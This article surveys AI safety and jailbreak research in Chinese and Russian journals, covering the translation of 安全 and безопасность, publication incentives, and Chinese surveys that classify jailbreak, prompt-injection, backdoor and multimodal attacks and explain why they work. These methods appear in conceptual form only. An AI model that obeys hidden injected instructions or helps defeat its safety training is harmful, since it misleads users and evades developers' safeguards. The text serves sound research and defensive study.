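# AI safety and jailbreak research in Chinese and Russian national journals and institutes

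## The research and the words used for it

AI safety research studies how AI systems fail or do harm, on their own or when someone provokes them, and what developers can do about it. Most of its well-known papers and benchmarks are in English. Researchers in China and Russia contribute to that literature, but they also publish in journals in their own languages and work for institutes that issue reports and technical standards. Few English readers see these journals or reports. The handful of technical terms a newcomer needs translate fairly well between the three languages, but the word "safety" does not.

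### Four technical terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. For example, an attacker might change the colour of many pixels in a photograph of a pear by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that an image classifier that labelled the original "pear" labels the altered version "teapot". Security engineers call this an evasion attack when someone does it to a system already in use, and the term also appears in Russian abstracts.

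A jailbreak is an input that leads a language model to produce something its developers used safety training to prevent. Suppose a company trains the model in a children's reading app never to swear. A user who asks for a story about a bad-tempered pirate and gets swearing has jailbroken the model. The request counts as a jailbreak because the company ruled out swearing, even though swearing is in character for a pirate.

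The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that get a prohibited answer from the model. If testers try 200 pirate stories on the reading app and 30 of them produce swearing, the rate is 15 percent. The rate depends on which stories the testers picked and on whether they count "blast" as swearing, so two models with equally good defences may have rates of 15 percent in one paper and 40 percent in another.

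Alignment means making a model's behaviour match the intentions or values it ought to serve. For example, a school wants a tutoring model to teach arithmetic, but the developer trains it on pupils' ratings. Pupils give high ratings to finished answers, so the model learns to hand those over instead of teaching. This is a failure of alignment even though nobody has attacked the model.

Specialists usually distinguish alignment from robustness, a model's ability to withstand outside disturbance. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows Chinese work in the field, makes this distinction in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) and puts jailbreaking research under robustness. The two overlap here, because the training that a jailbreak defeats is itself alignment work.

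### One word for safety and security

The Chinese phrase translated as "AI safety" is usually 人工智能安全 (*réngōng zhìnéng ānquán*). The first four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the last two, 安全, mean both "safety" and "security".

Engineers who write in English have good reasons to distinguish safety from security. In *此安全非彼安全* ("This 安全 is not that 安全"), Zhao (2026), of Wuhan University, uses a short definition from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings and security concerns the harm the surroundings may do to the system. A car that misjudges distances in fog has a safety problem, while a car whose software a thief has altered has a security problem. The paper's opening example is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute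 in February 2025, with more weight on national security and criminal misuse. With the usual translations of "safety" and "security", the two names are the same in Chinese.

He wrote that Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security but have to work it out from context every time, because titles, keywords and standards indexes have no simple way to record it. He gave the example of a carmaker that claims to have a countermeasure for every hazard it has identified in a self-driving system. An attacker bypasses the signature check on a software update and changes a threshold in the car's perception system. This is a security attack, but it defeats the carmaker's safety claim. Reviewers working from documents that use 安全 for both may ask whether the list of hazards is complete without ever asking for an analysis of possible attackers.

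Zhao proposed keeping 安全 for safety and using 安保 (*ānbǎo*, closer to "guarding") for security, without changing the official names of laws and standards. He acknowledged that settled usage is the strongest objection to this. For now, 安全 in a Chinese title can still mean either safety or security.

In its translations, Concordia AI writes "AI safety/security" wherever the meaning is unclear. For its survey, it defined AI safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI, such as accidents and misuse, and AI security as the protection of AI systems from attack and compromise. The survey left out topics that concern only security, such as the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the physical protection of laboratories. It included topics that fall under both definitions, such as robustness to adversarial attack, so either English word fits research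 on adversarial examples and jailbreaks.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, also used "safety/security" for the unclear cases in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), and chose one word where the context allowed. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do work like that of the British and American institutes, uses "safety/security" in most of the titles it translates, a choice made partly to save time.

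Other translators choose either "safety" or "security" for 安全. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), a set of excerpts from a white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, a government think tank), has "AI Security" in its heading. An English reader would expect the white paper to be about hackers, but it also covers algorithms that nobody can explain, ethics and structural unemployment. The choice can vary even within one list. *AI Safety in China #26*, a 2026 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, gives the year's priorities of TC260, a committee of China's national standards body. They include "agent safety", "AI safety guardrails" and "AI application security classification", though the Chinese very likely has 安全 in every line.

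Chinese officials have also often used 安全, when discussing AI, to mean political control over what a system produces, a sense that neither English word suggests. Sheehan told the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, that the Communist Party's talk of AI 安全 had mostly concerned ideology, stability and content, but had recently begun to move towards the Western sense. His main evidence is a July 2024 decision by the Party leadership that calls for oversight of AI 安全. The phrase appears in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, while generative AI content is covered in a separate section. Sheehan inferred that the leadership had large-scale dangers to the public in mind, though he could not tell which ones.

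Alex Colville was more sceptical in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on 人工智能安全, which the English version renders as "AI safety and security". Ten of the 17 also contributed to standards that China's internet regulator released the following March, and the standards' list of 31 main 安全 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". Sheehan and Colville were reading different documents, and each seems right about his own. Neither document establishes what 安全 means in a given journal article, so that has to be determined by reading the article.

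An author writing in English can choose between "safety" and "security", but Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) complained in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that English-speaking specialists sometimes use the two terms interchangeably.

Russian authors have the same difficulty as Chinese ones, because безопасность (*bezopasnost'*) is just as broad, covering both safety and security. The entry for ядерная безопасность in Multitran, a user-written online dictionary, gives the international definitions of both nuclear safety (preventing accidents) and nuclear security (preventing theft and sabotage). In AI research, *Specific features of ensuring the functional safety of automated systems* (Gavrilov and Zatsarinny, 2024) is a Russian-language article whose English record has "functional safety" in the title and "functional security" among the keywords, almost certainly for the same Russian phrase. Its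 abstract is largely about attacks. Gavrilov and Zatsarinny argued that ordinary protection against unauthorised access stops most attacks specific to AI, and that protection against evasion attacks depends on the quality of the AI system and its training data.

### What a title does to its reader

A translator could correctly render the invented Chinese journal title 大语言模型安全风险与防护研究 as either "Safety Risks of Large Language Models and Safeguards against Them" or "Security Risks of Large Language Models and Protective Measures", because 安全 means both "safety" and "security". An English reader who follows AI safety would open the article under the first title but may well skip it under the second, expecting it to be about data leaks and stolen passwords.

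An article about jailbreaks counts as AI safety research under at least one widely used definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University defines the field as research focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real conditions. The definition covers adversarial inputs, alignment and explainability, but excludes most work on privacy. It also excludes the use of AI to detect network intruders, which the CAICT white paper treats as part of AI 安全. A translator who always writes "safety" for 安全 therefore makes the opposite mistake and sends readers looking for AI safety research to papers on intrusion detection.

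A paper's English title can mislead readers by using "security" for what English speakers usually call AI safety. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Lab, a state research institution, published a paper with several co-authors on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. According to Sheehan, they argued that such a system might repeatedly improve itself until it far surpassed humans, and that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". This topic fits the narrow English sense of AI safety as well as almost any, but the English title listed in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* is "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence".

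Russian authors have another term that avoids the choice, доверенный искусственный интеллект (trusted AI), an umbrella term for AI systems that are robust, explainable and secure. *Trusted artificial intelligence* (Turdakov, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2022), a short overview by twenty authors, sets out a research programme under that name. It starts from software engineering, arguing that AI brings threats that existing tools for secure software development cannot handle well. The keywords include attacks on machine learning and explainable AI, which both fall inside Georgetown's definition. But the English title, abstract and keywords contain neither "safety" nor "alignment", so someone who searches for those words would probably miss the article.

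### Three channels of release

Chinese and Russian researchers release their work through three channels. Foreign readers are most familiar with English-language conference papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical harm, came out this way. By mid-2026, the Concordia AI database listed 50 to 60 Chinese safety papers a month in this channel, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*.

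The second channel is national journals, which Chinese or Russian institutions run and publish mostly in the national language. Without help, a foreign reader can often read only the English title, abstract and keywords, so the choice between "safety" and "security" causes the most confusion here. The English record of Gavrilov and Zatsarinny's twelve-page article is a single paragraph with a few keywords. Some articles also appear in full in an English-language journal, as the overview by Turdakov and colleagues did in *Doklady Mathematics*.

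The third channel consists of reports, white papers and standards published by institutes. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, presented a CAICT report in *ChinAI #343* under the title "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report". Its four authors have ties to an industry alliance, CAICT and two ministries, including the Ministry of Public Security. They cite an English-language study of jailbreaks from a German research centre, which suggests that knowledge passes easily from English into Chinese. Some of these documents are long and technical. In 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It includes 11 threats and eight proposals for new standards, according to Concordia AI's summary in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

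A test that one research group might suggest in a journal can become a condition for launching a model in China if it is written into a standard. According to the China Media Project, a company cannot legally launch a model there until it has filed the model with the internet regulator and met the regulator's standards. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated an early Chinese standard for generative AI and counted more than 30 risks in it, from algorithmic bias to the wrong answers about Chinese history.

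The national journals and the institute documents are the subject here, and the English papers serve as the comparison.

Four databases hold much of the journal literature. China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) is the largest database of Chinese academic writing, though readers abroad cannot open all of it. eLIBRARY is the main Russian index of scholarly articles and hosts the national citation index. CyberLeninka is a free library of full-text Russian articles. Math-Net.Ru, run by the Steklov Mathematical Institute in Moscow, covers mathematics and parts of computer science and offers its records in Russian and English.

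That leaves two questions. Does the work in Chinese and Russian contain anything that the English work lacks? And who reads it?

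## Why researchers publish in national journals

Many Chinese and Russian researchers publish in national journals partly because universities, ministries and funders reward it, even though writing in English would be a better way to reach foreign readers. A paper may count towards a doctorate, satisfy a grant's reporting requirements or earn a bonus. The rules differ between the two countries and, within China, between universities.

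### China's graded journals

China had 5,337 science and technology journals in 2025, up from 5,020 in 2016, according to People's Daily Online's Japanese edition (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology, the umbrella body for the country's scientific societies, runs a programme in which these societies grade the journals in their own fields. For the 2021 round, the China Computer Federation, the professional society for computing, set up a committee in May 2021, took recommendations from its specialist groups and voted on 67 journals in January 2022. The federation (2022) then posted the result and allowed a week for objections, but would consider only those from people who gave their real names and specific facts.

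The list has three tiers. T1, the highest, has 16 journals, including *Chinese Journal of Computers*, *Journal of Software* and *Journal of Computer Research and Development*. T2 has 21, including *Journal of Cyber Security*. T3 has 30, including *Netinfo Security*, which the federation runs jointly with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Chinese institutions run all 67 journals, but 16 publish in English and one in both Chinese and English.

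Other lists grade Chinese and foreign journals together. The Chinese Institute of Electronics puts *Journal of Software* in the same top tier as the transactions of the Association for Computing Machinery, an American society whose journals are among the best known in the field. The China Instrument and Control Society (2025) also graded the two together when it revised its list for a neighbouring field under the same national programme. In September 2026 a state information institute released a list of the world's leading journals. Xinhua's *China releases list of world's leading sci-tech journals* (2026) presented it as a fair standard across countries and languages. The list's 6,132 journals include 353 Chinese ones, or about 6 percent.

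A journal's tier helps an author only if an employer or funder rewards it. In deciding what to reward, Chinese universities rely much more on a separate federation list, which grades international conferences and journals A, B or C.

### The 2020 guidance and the domestic quotas

For years Chinese universities judged researchers largely by their papers in the Science Citation Index (SCI), an international index of mostly English-language journals. In February 2020 they were told to stop in two documents. The education and science ministries (2020) wrote that the number of SCI papers, citations and impact factors are not a direct basis for judging academic quality, and that some universities had come to treat these figures as the fundamental aim of research.

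The other document, issued a day earlier by the science ministry, contains the rule that favours national journals. The document covers evaluations of state research projects, laboratories, institutes, prizes and talent schemes. For these evaluations, researchers in basic science submit a few "representative works" instead of a full list of publications, and at least a third of those works should in principle be from domestic journals. A project may normally submit five works at most, in which case at least two should be from domestic journals.

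The quota is weaker than it sounds. A domestic journal can publish in English, and the state is founding more that do. The office of the national journal excellence programme (2025) invited bids for up to 70 new journals, of which at most ten could be in Chinese. The science ministry also classed papers presented at top conferences, in China or abroad, as "high-quality papers", along with those in the best domestic journals. Applied research has no quota, because evaluators may not use papers as a criterion for applied projects or ask applicants to list them. The document therefore gives an engineer who builds a content filter for a language model no incentive to publish in any journal, Chinese or foreign.

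The ministry issued the measures as a trial and promised to review them after a year. Chen Yunwei and Zhang Zhiqiang (2020), who study research evaluation, wrote soon afterwards that abolishing the old evaluation standard would be easier than finding a new one. The practice of requiring a share of papers to be in domestic journals has continued, but the share is lower. China Daily reported in April 2026 that the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main funder of basic research, requires at least 20 percent of representative papers to be in domestic journals for all projects funded since 2025. The rules for national science awards also call for a gradual rise in the domestic share.

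The foundation's notice on applications and final reports (2026), published in January, does not include that quota. This is consistent with the quota being in force, because the final reports it covers are for grants that ended in 2025 and began before the quota did. Most projects subject to the quota have yet to report. For a project with five representative papers, 20 percent is one paper, which may be in English.

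The foundation also requires any paper a grant holder lists to have already appeared, acknowledge the grant by number and belong to the funded topic. The notice does not exclude survey articles, which classify and summarise existing research without a new experiment. *Jailbreak Attack for Large Language Models* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) is one such survey and acknowledges a grant from the foundation. Four master's students and an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University wrote the 26-page article, which appeared in *Journal of Computer Research and Development*.

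Publication fees may also lead some researchers to choose national journals. UKSG's *Major Chinese funder to stop paying fees for 30 open-access journals* (2026) relayed a *Science* report that the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has more than 50,000 researchers, planned to stop paying for publication in dozens of expensive international journals. This probably matters more to biologists than to AI researchers, whose main conferences rely on registration fees.

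### What a Chinese doctorate requires

Doctoral students write many of the papers in this field, and their universities set the publication rules. These rules usually adopt the China Computer Federation's A, B and C classes for international venues and place Chinese-language journals below the top level, as at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Beijing Jiaotong University, Changchun University of Science and Technology and Zhejiang University of Technology (2025).

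| University | Paper at a class A international conference | Article in *Journal of Software* | International venues level with *Journal of Software* |
|---|---|---|---|
| USTC | A | B | Class B conferences and journals |
| Beijing Jiaotong (cybersecurity) | A+ or A | B | Class B conferences and journals |
| Changchun | A | B | Class B journals only |
| Zhejiang University of Technology | 1 | 3 | Class C conferences and journals |

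The differences matter to a student whose work is good but not outstanding. At Changchun a paper at a class B conference earns only a C, so *Journal of Software* is the better choice. At Zhejiang University of Technology the same conference paper counts for more than the journal article. The more specialised Chinese security journals rank lower still. Beijing Jiaotong gives *Journal of Cyber Security* and *Netinfo Security* a C.

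Suppose a doctoral student at USTC has invented a new defence against jailbreaks and written a survey of earlier defences. Under the rules in force since 1 May 2026, one A result and one B result are enough for the degree, as are three Bs or certain combinations of Bs and Cs.

The university gives a paper on a new method its highest rating if it appears at an English-language conference. It gives an A for any conference in the federation's class A and for several others it has chosen, such as the machine-learning conference ICLR and the security conference NDSS. The same paper would get a B in *Journal of Software*, or if a class A conference accepted it only as a short paper or for its "Findings", a companion volume for papers not accepted for the main programme.

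The survey can be published in fewer places, since the big conferences mostly want new results. In *Journal of Computer Research and Development* it earns a B, which completes the requirement when combined with the A for the method. In a lesser Chinese journal it earns a C, and an A with a single C does not meet the requirement. The survey could also go to an English-language journal. Most foreign-language SCI journals earn a B, and international ones in the top two of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' four bands earn an A. Based on credit alone, the student should try a leading English-language journal first and a leading Chinese one second.

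The gap can be wider for lecturers. Changzhou University gives 5,000 points for a paper at a listed top conference and 500 for an article in an ordinary Chinese core journal, or 1,000 if the journal is in the international Engineering Index. The 500 points count towards a lecturer's workload but not towards performance pay. A few leading Chinese journals, such as *Science China*, also earn 5,000. The list has only five conferences, and it leaves out language-processing conferences and the large general machine-learning conferences, where much jailbreak research appears. A national standard is worth 6,000 points if the university leads the work. USTC also counts a student's named part in writing a published national standard as a B, but only once. People who test AI systems for a living may therefore get more credit for work on standards than for either kind of publication.

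Some universities have gone further and made a Chinese-language article compulsory. In 2021 Harbin Engineering University normally required its computer science doctoral students to publish at least one article in an international journal and one in a Chinese core journal, though it exempted foreign students from the Chinese requirement. Changchun University of Science and Technology (2021) required a Chinese-language article in every route to the degree. For students who entered in 2025, at least two of Changchun's routes require an SCI article instead, the opposite of what the ministries seemed to want in 2020.

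Publication rules may also be weakening. China's new Degree Law took effect in January 2025, and Zhejiang University of Technology rewrote its rules under the law that June. The university now awards the degree mainly on the basis of the thesis and treats published papers as an "important reference" for judging the thesis's quality.

### Russia's two lists and its index

In Russia, the state sets the minimum number of publications for most research degrees. The Higher Attestation Commission (VAK, from its Russian initials) oversees these degrees and keeps a list of approved peer-reviewed journals. Under the government's 2013 regulation, a student seeking a candidate of sciences degree, the closest equivalent to a PhD, in a technical field must publish the main results of the thesis in at least two articles in approved journals. A patent or a registered computer program can replace an article.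 VAK approves journals for particular specialities, and AI and information security are separate specialities, so an article on adversarial examples may count towards a degree in one but not the other. A few universities, including Moscow State University, award their own degrees and set their own rules.

The Russian Science Citation Index is a database for counting articles and citations. Its English name causes some confusion because it refers to both the very broad national index on eLIBRARY and a selection of several hundred of the better journals, which is usually called RSCI even in Russian. Inclusion in the broad index is little evidence of quality, and evaluators give much more weight to the selection.

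Until 2022 the ministry and the main funders also expected papers in journals indexed by Web of Science or Scopus, the two big international databases. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Clarivate, the owner of Web of Science, closed its business in Russia, and several large Western publishers stopped selling there. In March 2022 the Russian government suspended its requirements to publish in journals indexed by the two databases and to take part in foreign conferences. The suspension was due to end that year, but the government later extended it.

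Russian authors could still publish abroad, and most Western journals kept considering their manuscripts, but conferences became harder to attend. Visa and Mastercard stopped serving Russian-issued cards outside the country, which made registration fees hard to pay, and organisers had to check whether an author's institution was under sanctions. This probably affected computer scientists more than most researchers, because many of their best papers appear at conferences.

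The science ministry then needed its own standard, so it created the "White List", a national list of approved journals. The list began with about 30,000 titles, which the ministry sorted in 2023 into four levels, with level 1 the highest. Most of the titles were foreign because the compilers had started from the two international databases and added the RSCI selection. An article in a leading English-language journal could therefore still earn the highest grade. VAK graded its own list separately, in three categories.

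A Moscow student with the same two manuscripts would place them differently under the rules in force in 2023. The degree regulation requires two articles presenting the main results of the thesis. The new method is the main result, so the student has a strong reason to publish it in VAK-approved journals, perhaps as one article on the theory and another on the experiments. A foreign conference paper might do more for the student's reputation but might not count towards the degree. The survey contains none of the student's own results, so a dissertation council could reasonably refuse to count it as one of the two articles. It would still add to the institute's publication count, and would add most in a journal ranked high on the White List.

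### Secrecy and review before publication

Some research never reaches a journal. In 2020, the Chinese science ministry told universities and institutes to strictly review any paper that might involve national security or secrets. The National Natural Science Foundation forbids secret or "sensitive" information in applications and reports, and it publishes the final reports in full. In Russia, many institutes and journals ask for a signed expert opinion that a manuscript contains nothing restricted.

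People who do secret work can earn credit without publishing. Zhejiang University of Technology has separate degree rules for students on classified military projects. The education and science ministries advised against using papers to judge defence research at all, and Changzhou University awards points for classified projects according to the money they bring in. None of these documents mentions jailbreaks or AI safety, or shows whether reviewers have held back papers on them. The survey by Li and colleagues, which covers published attacks family by family, shows that the subject is not off limits.

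### Do new methods go abroad and surveys stay at home?

Judging by the Chinese rules, researchers may send new methods to English-language conferences, where they get the most credit, and surveys and applied work to national journals.

The evidence on incentives supports the first half well. All four universities in the table rank a class A conference above the best Chinese-language journals, though Changzhou ranks its listed conferences level with the leading Chinese journals and above ordinary ones. Chinese scientists also continued to publish internationally after the 2020 guidance. They accounted for nearly a third of all SCI papers in 2024, according to Logos Press' *China plans to reduce scientific publications in foreign journals*, a secondary news report whose figure covers all sciences, not just computing.

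The half of the hypothesis about surveys has weaker support. Chinese rules for doctoral students give credit by venue, not by type of article, so a survey in *Journal of Software* counts the same as a paper on a new method there. A survey in a good English journal counts as much or more. If surveys are in fact concentrated in Chinese journals, the more likely reasons are that conferences seldom take them, English journals are hard to get into, and a survey in Chinese is useful to Chinese students and engineers. The case of Li and colleagues fits the hypothesis but does little to explain it, since USTC, for example, asks its master's students for a "research" paper, and a committee might not accept a survey as one.

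In China, evaluators of applied projects are supposed to disregard papers, and standards can earn researchers more than articles. Some applied work may therefore appear in institute reports and standards instead of journals.

The hypothesis looks wrong for Russia, at least for students under the VAK rules. Those rules encourage students to publish new methods in approved journals, many of them Russian, and give them little reason to write surveys. If incentives determine what researchers publish in national journals, Russian journals should contain a larger share of original experiments than Chinese ones. Comparing the journals' contents would test this.

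## Jailbreak and adversarial-attack research in Chinese journals

Between May 2024 and early 2026, Chinese journals published at least eight surveys that cover jailbreaks. The surveys differ in how they classify attacks and explain why jailbreaks work, but most of the experiments they describe first appeared in English. English readers are least likely to be familiar with the surveys' discussion of Chinese law, which makes companies responsible for kinds of output that English-language safety tests seldom cover.

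### Journals and authors

*Journal of Computer Research and Development*, a T1 journal, published three of the eight. Its May 2024 issue had a special topic on the safety of large models, introduced by *亦正亦邪大模型* ("Large Models, Both Good and Evil"), and included the survey by Li Nan and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In 2025 the journal published *Survey of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* by Tai and colleagues, and *Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models*, a 40-page article by Jiang, Yang and colleagues, led by Zhejiang University.

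Five other journals published one survey each. *A Review of Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Journal of Cyber Security*. *大语言模型越狱攻击* ("Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models") (Li Xitao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Xi'an Jiaotong University, appeared in *Scientia Sinica Informationis*. *Recent progress of the security research for multimodal large models* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), in *Journal of Image and Graphics*, covers models that take images or sound as well as text. Sichuan University's natural science journal published *A review of black-box jailbreak attacks on large language models for optimization* (Tao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), and *Computer Engineering and Applications* published *Overview of Security Research on Jailbreak Attacks Against Generative Large Models* (Li Yan, Wang and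 Wang, 2026).

Most of the authors work in university departments of computing or cybersecurity, and not only at famous universities. Li Yan and co-authors are at Inner Mongolia University of Technology, and a research centre for the region's universities funded their work. The multimodal survey has eleven authors from eight institutions, including a university in Shenzhen that Moscow State University and a Beijing university run jointly. Liu Aishan, of Beihang University in Beijing, co-wrote both that survey and the one by Liang and colleagues. A few authors have military employers. The survey by Tao and colleagues was a joint project of the army's engineering university and Sichuan University, and one of Jiang's co-authors works at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons.

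| Survey | How it divides up attacks or risks |
|---|---|
| Li Nan and colleagues (2024) | By who or what writes the prompt: a person, a language model or an optimisation algorithm |
| Liang and colleagues (2024) | By the strategy for generating the attack |
| Tai and colleagues (2025) | Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, jailbreaks and backdoors |
| Li Xitao and colleagues (2025) | By the method, object and target of the attack |
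| Guo and colleagues (2025) | Seven risks, from adversarial examples to bias |
| Jiang and colleagues (2025) | Older attacks on models, newer harms from models, and threats to privacy |
| Tao and colleagues (2026) | Black-box jailbreaks only |
| Li Yan and colleagues (2026) | Jailbreaks of language models and of multimodal models |

### How the surveys divide up attacks

In their tables, Li Nan and colleagues classify 13 attack methods as manually designed, six as model-generated and nine as optimisation-based. A person writes the manually designed attacks, and a second language model writes or revises the model-generated ones. In optimisation-based attacks, an algorithm tries many changes to a text and keeps those that make a prohibited answer more likely.

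Jailbreak attacks differ in how much access to the model they need. Manual and model-generated attacks are black-box, meaning the attacker only sends text to the model and reads the replies, as any customer can. Some optimisation-based attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker also needs the model's internal parameters. A company that keeps its parameters secret is still vulnerable to these attacks, because an attacker can develop a text on an open model and then use it on a closed one. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Zou and colleagues in which such texts also worked on ChatGPT and Claude.

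The families overlap more than the tables show. One of the optimisation methods starts from human-written prompts and improves them with an algorithm modelled on natural selection. Another, JADE, is a safety-testing platform that makes the grammar of its test questions increasingly complex until a model gives an unsafe answer. Depending on the user, JADE can serve as an attack or an evaluation.

Four months after that survey, Liang and colleagues complained that existing reviews mostly described attacks and neglected how they differed and were related. They also thought the lack of a thorough evaluation framework was holding back work on defences. The complaint is only partly fair to Li Nan and colleagues, who reviewed defences only briefly but did compare three families of attacks by the access they need, how readable their prompts are and whether they are automated. Liang and colleagues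 arranged defences by stage, from training to deployment, and discussed metrics and methods for evaluating each one.

Tai and colleagues discuss jailbreaks alongside three other attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model so that a secret trigger produces a response the attacker chose. A prompt injection gets a model to treat data as an instruction. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in content that the model will read for someone else. For example, a cook asks an assistant to summarise a recipe from a website, and the page contains a hidden instruction to recommend a certain brand of saucepan.

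Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that prompt injection and jailbreaking differ, but considered them much the same. The distinction matters because the two can require different defenses. Suppose a cook's AI assistant reads a website that contains an instruction to recommend a saucepan. Training the assistant to refuse harmful requests would not help the cook, because safety training does not forbid recommending a saucepan. The assistant would have to learn to tell the cook's instructions from the website's.

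Jiang and colleagues also had to separate two meanings of 安全, so they put the English words "security" and "safety" in their Chinese text, using "security" for harm to a model and "safety" for harm caused by it. The distinction mostly works, but they class attacks that waste a model's energy under "safety" because the wasted energy harms the environment, even though an attacker causes that harm. In one such attack they describe, a Microsoft translation service's response time rose from one millisecond to six seconds.

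Their treatment of jailbreaks as a kind of adversarial example is less convincing, because it does not fit their own definition. They write an adversarial example as x + δ, where x is a normal input and δ is a change whose size, ‖δ‖, is below a very small threshold ε. If the model M is a classifier, it must give x + δ the wrong label. If M writes text, they use a score E, which is 1 when the output matches human expectations and 0 when it does not, and require that E(M(x + δ)) = 0. The altered photograph of a pear meets the size limit, but a request wrapped in three pages of pirate story does not, even though it may well be a jailbreak.

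Some defences depend on the change to the input being small. Robustness certification, one of the two main defences against adversarial examples that Jiang and colleagues cover, guarantees that a model's answer stays the same for all changes within a set range, but this guarantee doesn't cover a jailbreak prompt that tells a long story.

Guo and colleagues extended the subject to images, distinguishing jailbreaks that use an image with a clear meaning, such as a picture of written words, from those that use an optimised image, whose pixels an algorithm has adjusted. A picture of words can get past a model whose safety training dealt only with typed text. Guo and colleagues also report that Ying and colleagues tested GPT-4o and its predecessors with text, images and audio, and found that adding audio made the models less safe. In 2026, Li Yan and colleagues reviewed text-only and multimodal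 models together, covering attacks, defences and frameworks for assessing safety separately.

### Why jailbreaks work

The best-known explanation in these surveys comes from a 2023 English-language paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, which proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives. The company behind the children's reading app trained its model both to do what users ask and never to swear, and a request for a bad-tempered pirate makes these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend to situations that its safety training did not cover. For example, if the model learned Welsh from its original training data but the company gave it safety training only in English, it could swear in Welsh because its training against swearing did not cover that language.

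In the original paper, mismatched generalisation means that a model's performance extends to domains that its safety training does not cover. Jiang and colleagues' short account almost reverses this, saying that the safety objective prevents the model's performance from extending to particular domains. Someone who knew the idea only from this Chinese survey might worry about models that perform poorly in Welsh, although the danger comes from models that perform well in it. Li Nan and colleagues use the idea correctly to explain attacks that rely on rarely used languages or ciphers.

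Li Xitao and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks have a single root cause, a mismatch between a model's "service attributes" and its values. Presumably this means that a model exists to serve its user, but its values sometimes require it not to. This is close to the competing-objectives explanation but bolder, because it is meant to account for jailbreaks in general.

It can be tested against the 13 manually designed methods that Li Nan and colleagues list in a table. They attribute three to competing objectives, which is another name for the mismatch. Four use a fictional setting or a change of context, and these also fit, because going along with a story is part of serving the user. Two exploit the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. These fit reasonably well, because following a user's examples makes a model more useful.

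The other four methods are harder to explain. Three of them rely on mismatched generalisation, as in the Welsh case, where the model answers because its values are never applied, not because service overrides them. Li Xitao and colleagues could reply that this is still a mismatch, because the model's service extends to Welsh and its values do not. But if "mismatch" covers this case too, it means little more than that the model gave an answer its developers had prohibited, which is what a jailbreak is. The last method changes the settings that control how the model chooses its next word. The model, the request and any conflict between service and values stay the same, so the conflict alone cannot explain why the model refuses under one setting and answers under another.

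Optimisation-based attacks seem to use both the sensitivity of neural networks and the model's readiness to help. Adversarial examples fool even image classifiers, which have no conflict between values and service to exploit, and Guo and colleagues say that multimodal models inherit this weakness from the deep neural networks they are built on. But the attack by Zou and colleagues makes the model more likely to begin a positive answer instead of a refusal. Guo and colleagues also describe an attack by Du and colleagues that measures a model's tendency to agree and then strengthens it.

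So the mismatch is probably a major cause of jailbreaks, but not the only one. It explains well why developers cannot simply train a model to refuse more. Jiang and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question containing the word "massacre" would be less useful for teaching history, and that a filter for sexual content could hinder sex education.

The explanation also affects what a developer should do next. The developer can teach a model with competing objectives which one comes first, and can add safety training in Welsh if that is what the model lacks. Neither remedy does much against a meaningless string of characters that an algorithm has found, so the developer also needs a way to check the input.

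### Prohibited answers and Chinese law

Jiang and colleagues list hallucination (plausible but false statements), toxic content and bias among the dangers of model output. They add a category for content that is none of these but breaks the law where the user lives. Their main example is China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, which require output to reflect core socialist values and forbid content that calls for the overthrow of the state or the socialist system.

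A figure in their article shows how this changes what counts as an unsafe answer. In one example, a model helps write a program to flood someone's mailbox, which nearly any developer would want to prevent. In another, a model explains how to reach blocked websites from China. An English-language safety test would probably treat the second answer as harmless or even helpful.

*Jailbreak Attack and Defense of Large Language Models*, a shorter Chinese overview, says that users who get a model to produce biased or violent content can put the company that runs it in breach of safety regulations. It ranks this among the most serious risks that large models face. An English-language paper on the same attacks would be more likely to begin with the harm to users or third parties than with the risk to the company.

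A model may have a higher attack success rate in a Chinese test than in an English one if Chinese testers count more kinds of answer as prohibited.

### Defences and their costs

Jiang and colleagues describe two English-language experiments that suggest safety training works much better on ordinary requests than on deliberate attacks. In the first, testers gave each prompt to a model 25 times. About 30 percent of prompts produced at least one toxic reply from GPT-3, which had no alignment training, compared with about 1 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had such training. In the second, Shen and colleagues collected 666 jailbreak prompts from four online platforms over six months. Some succeeded 99 percent of the time against ChatGPT and GPT-4.

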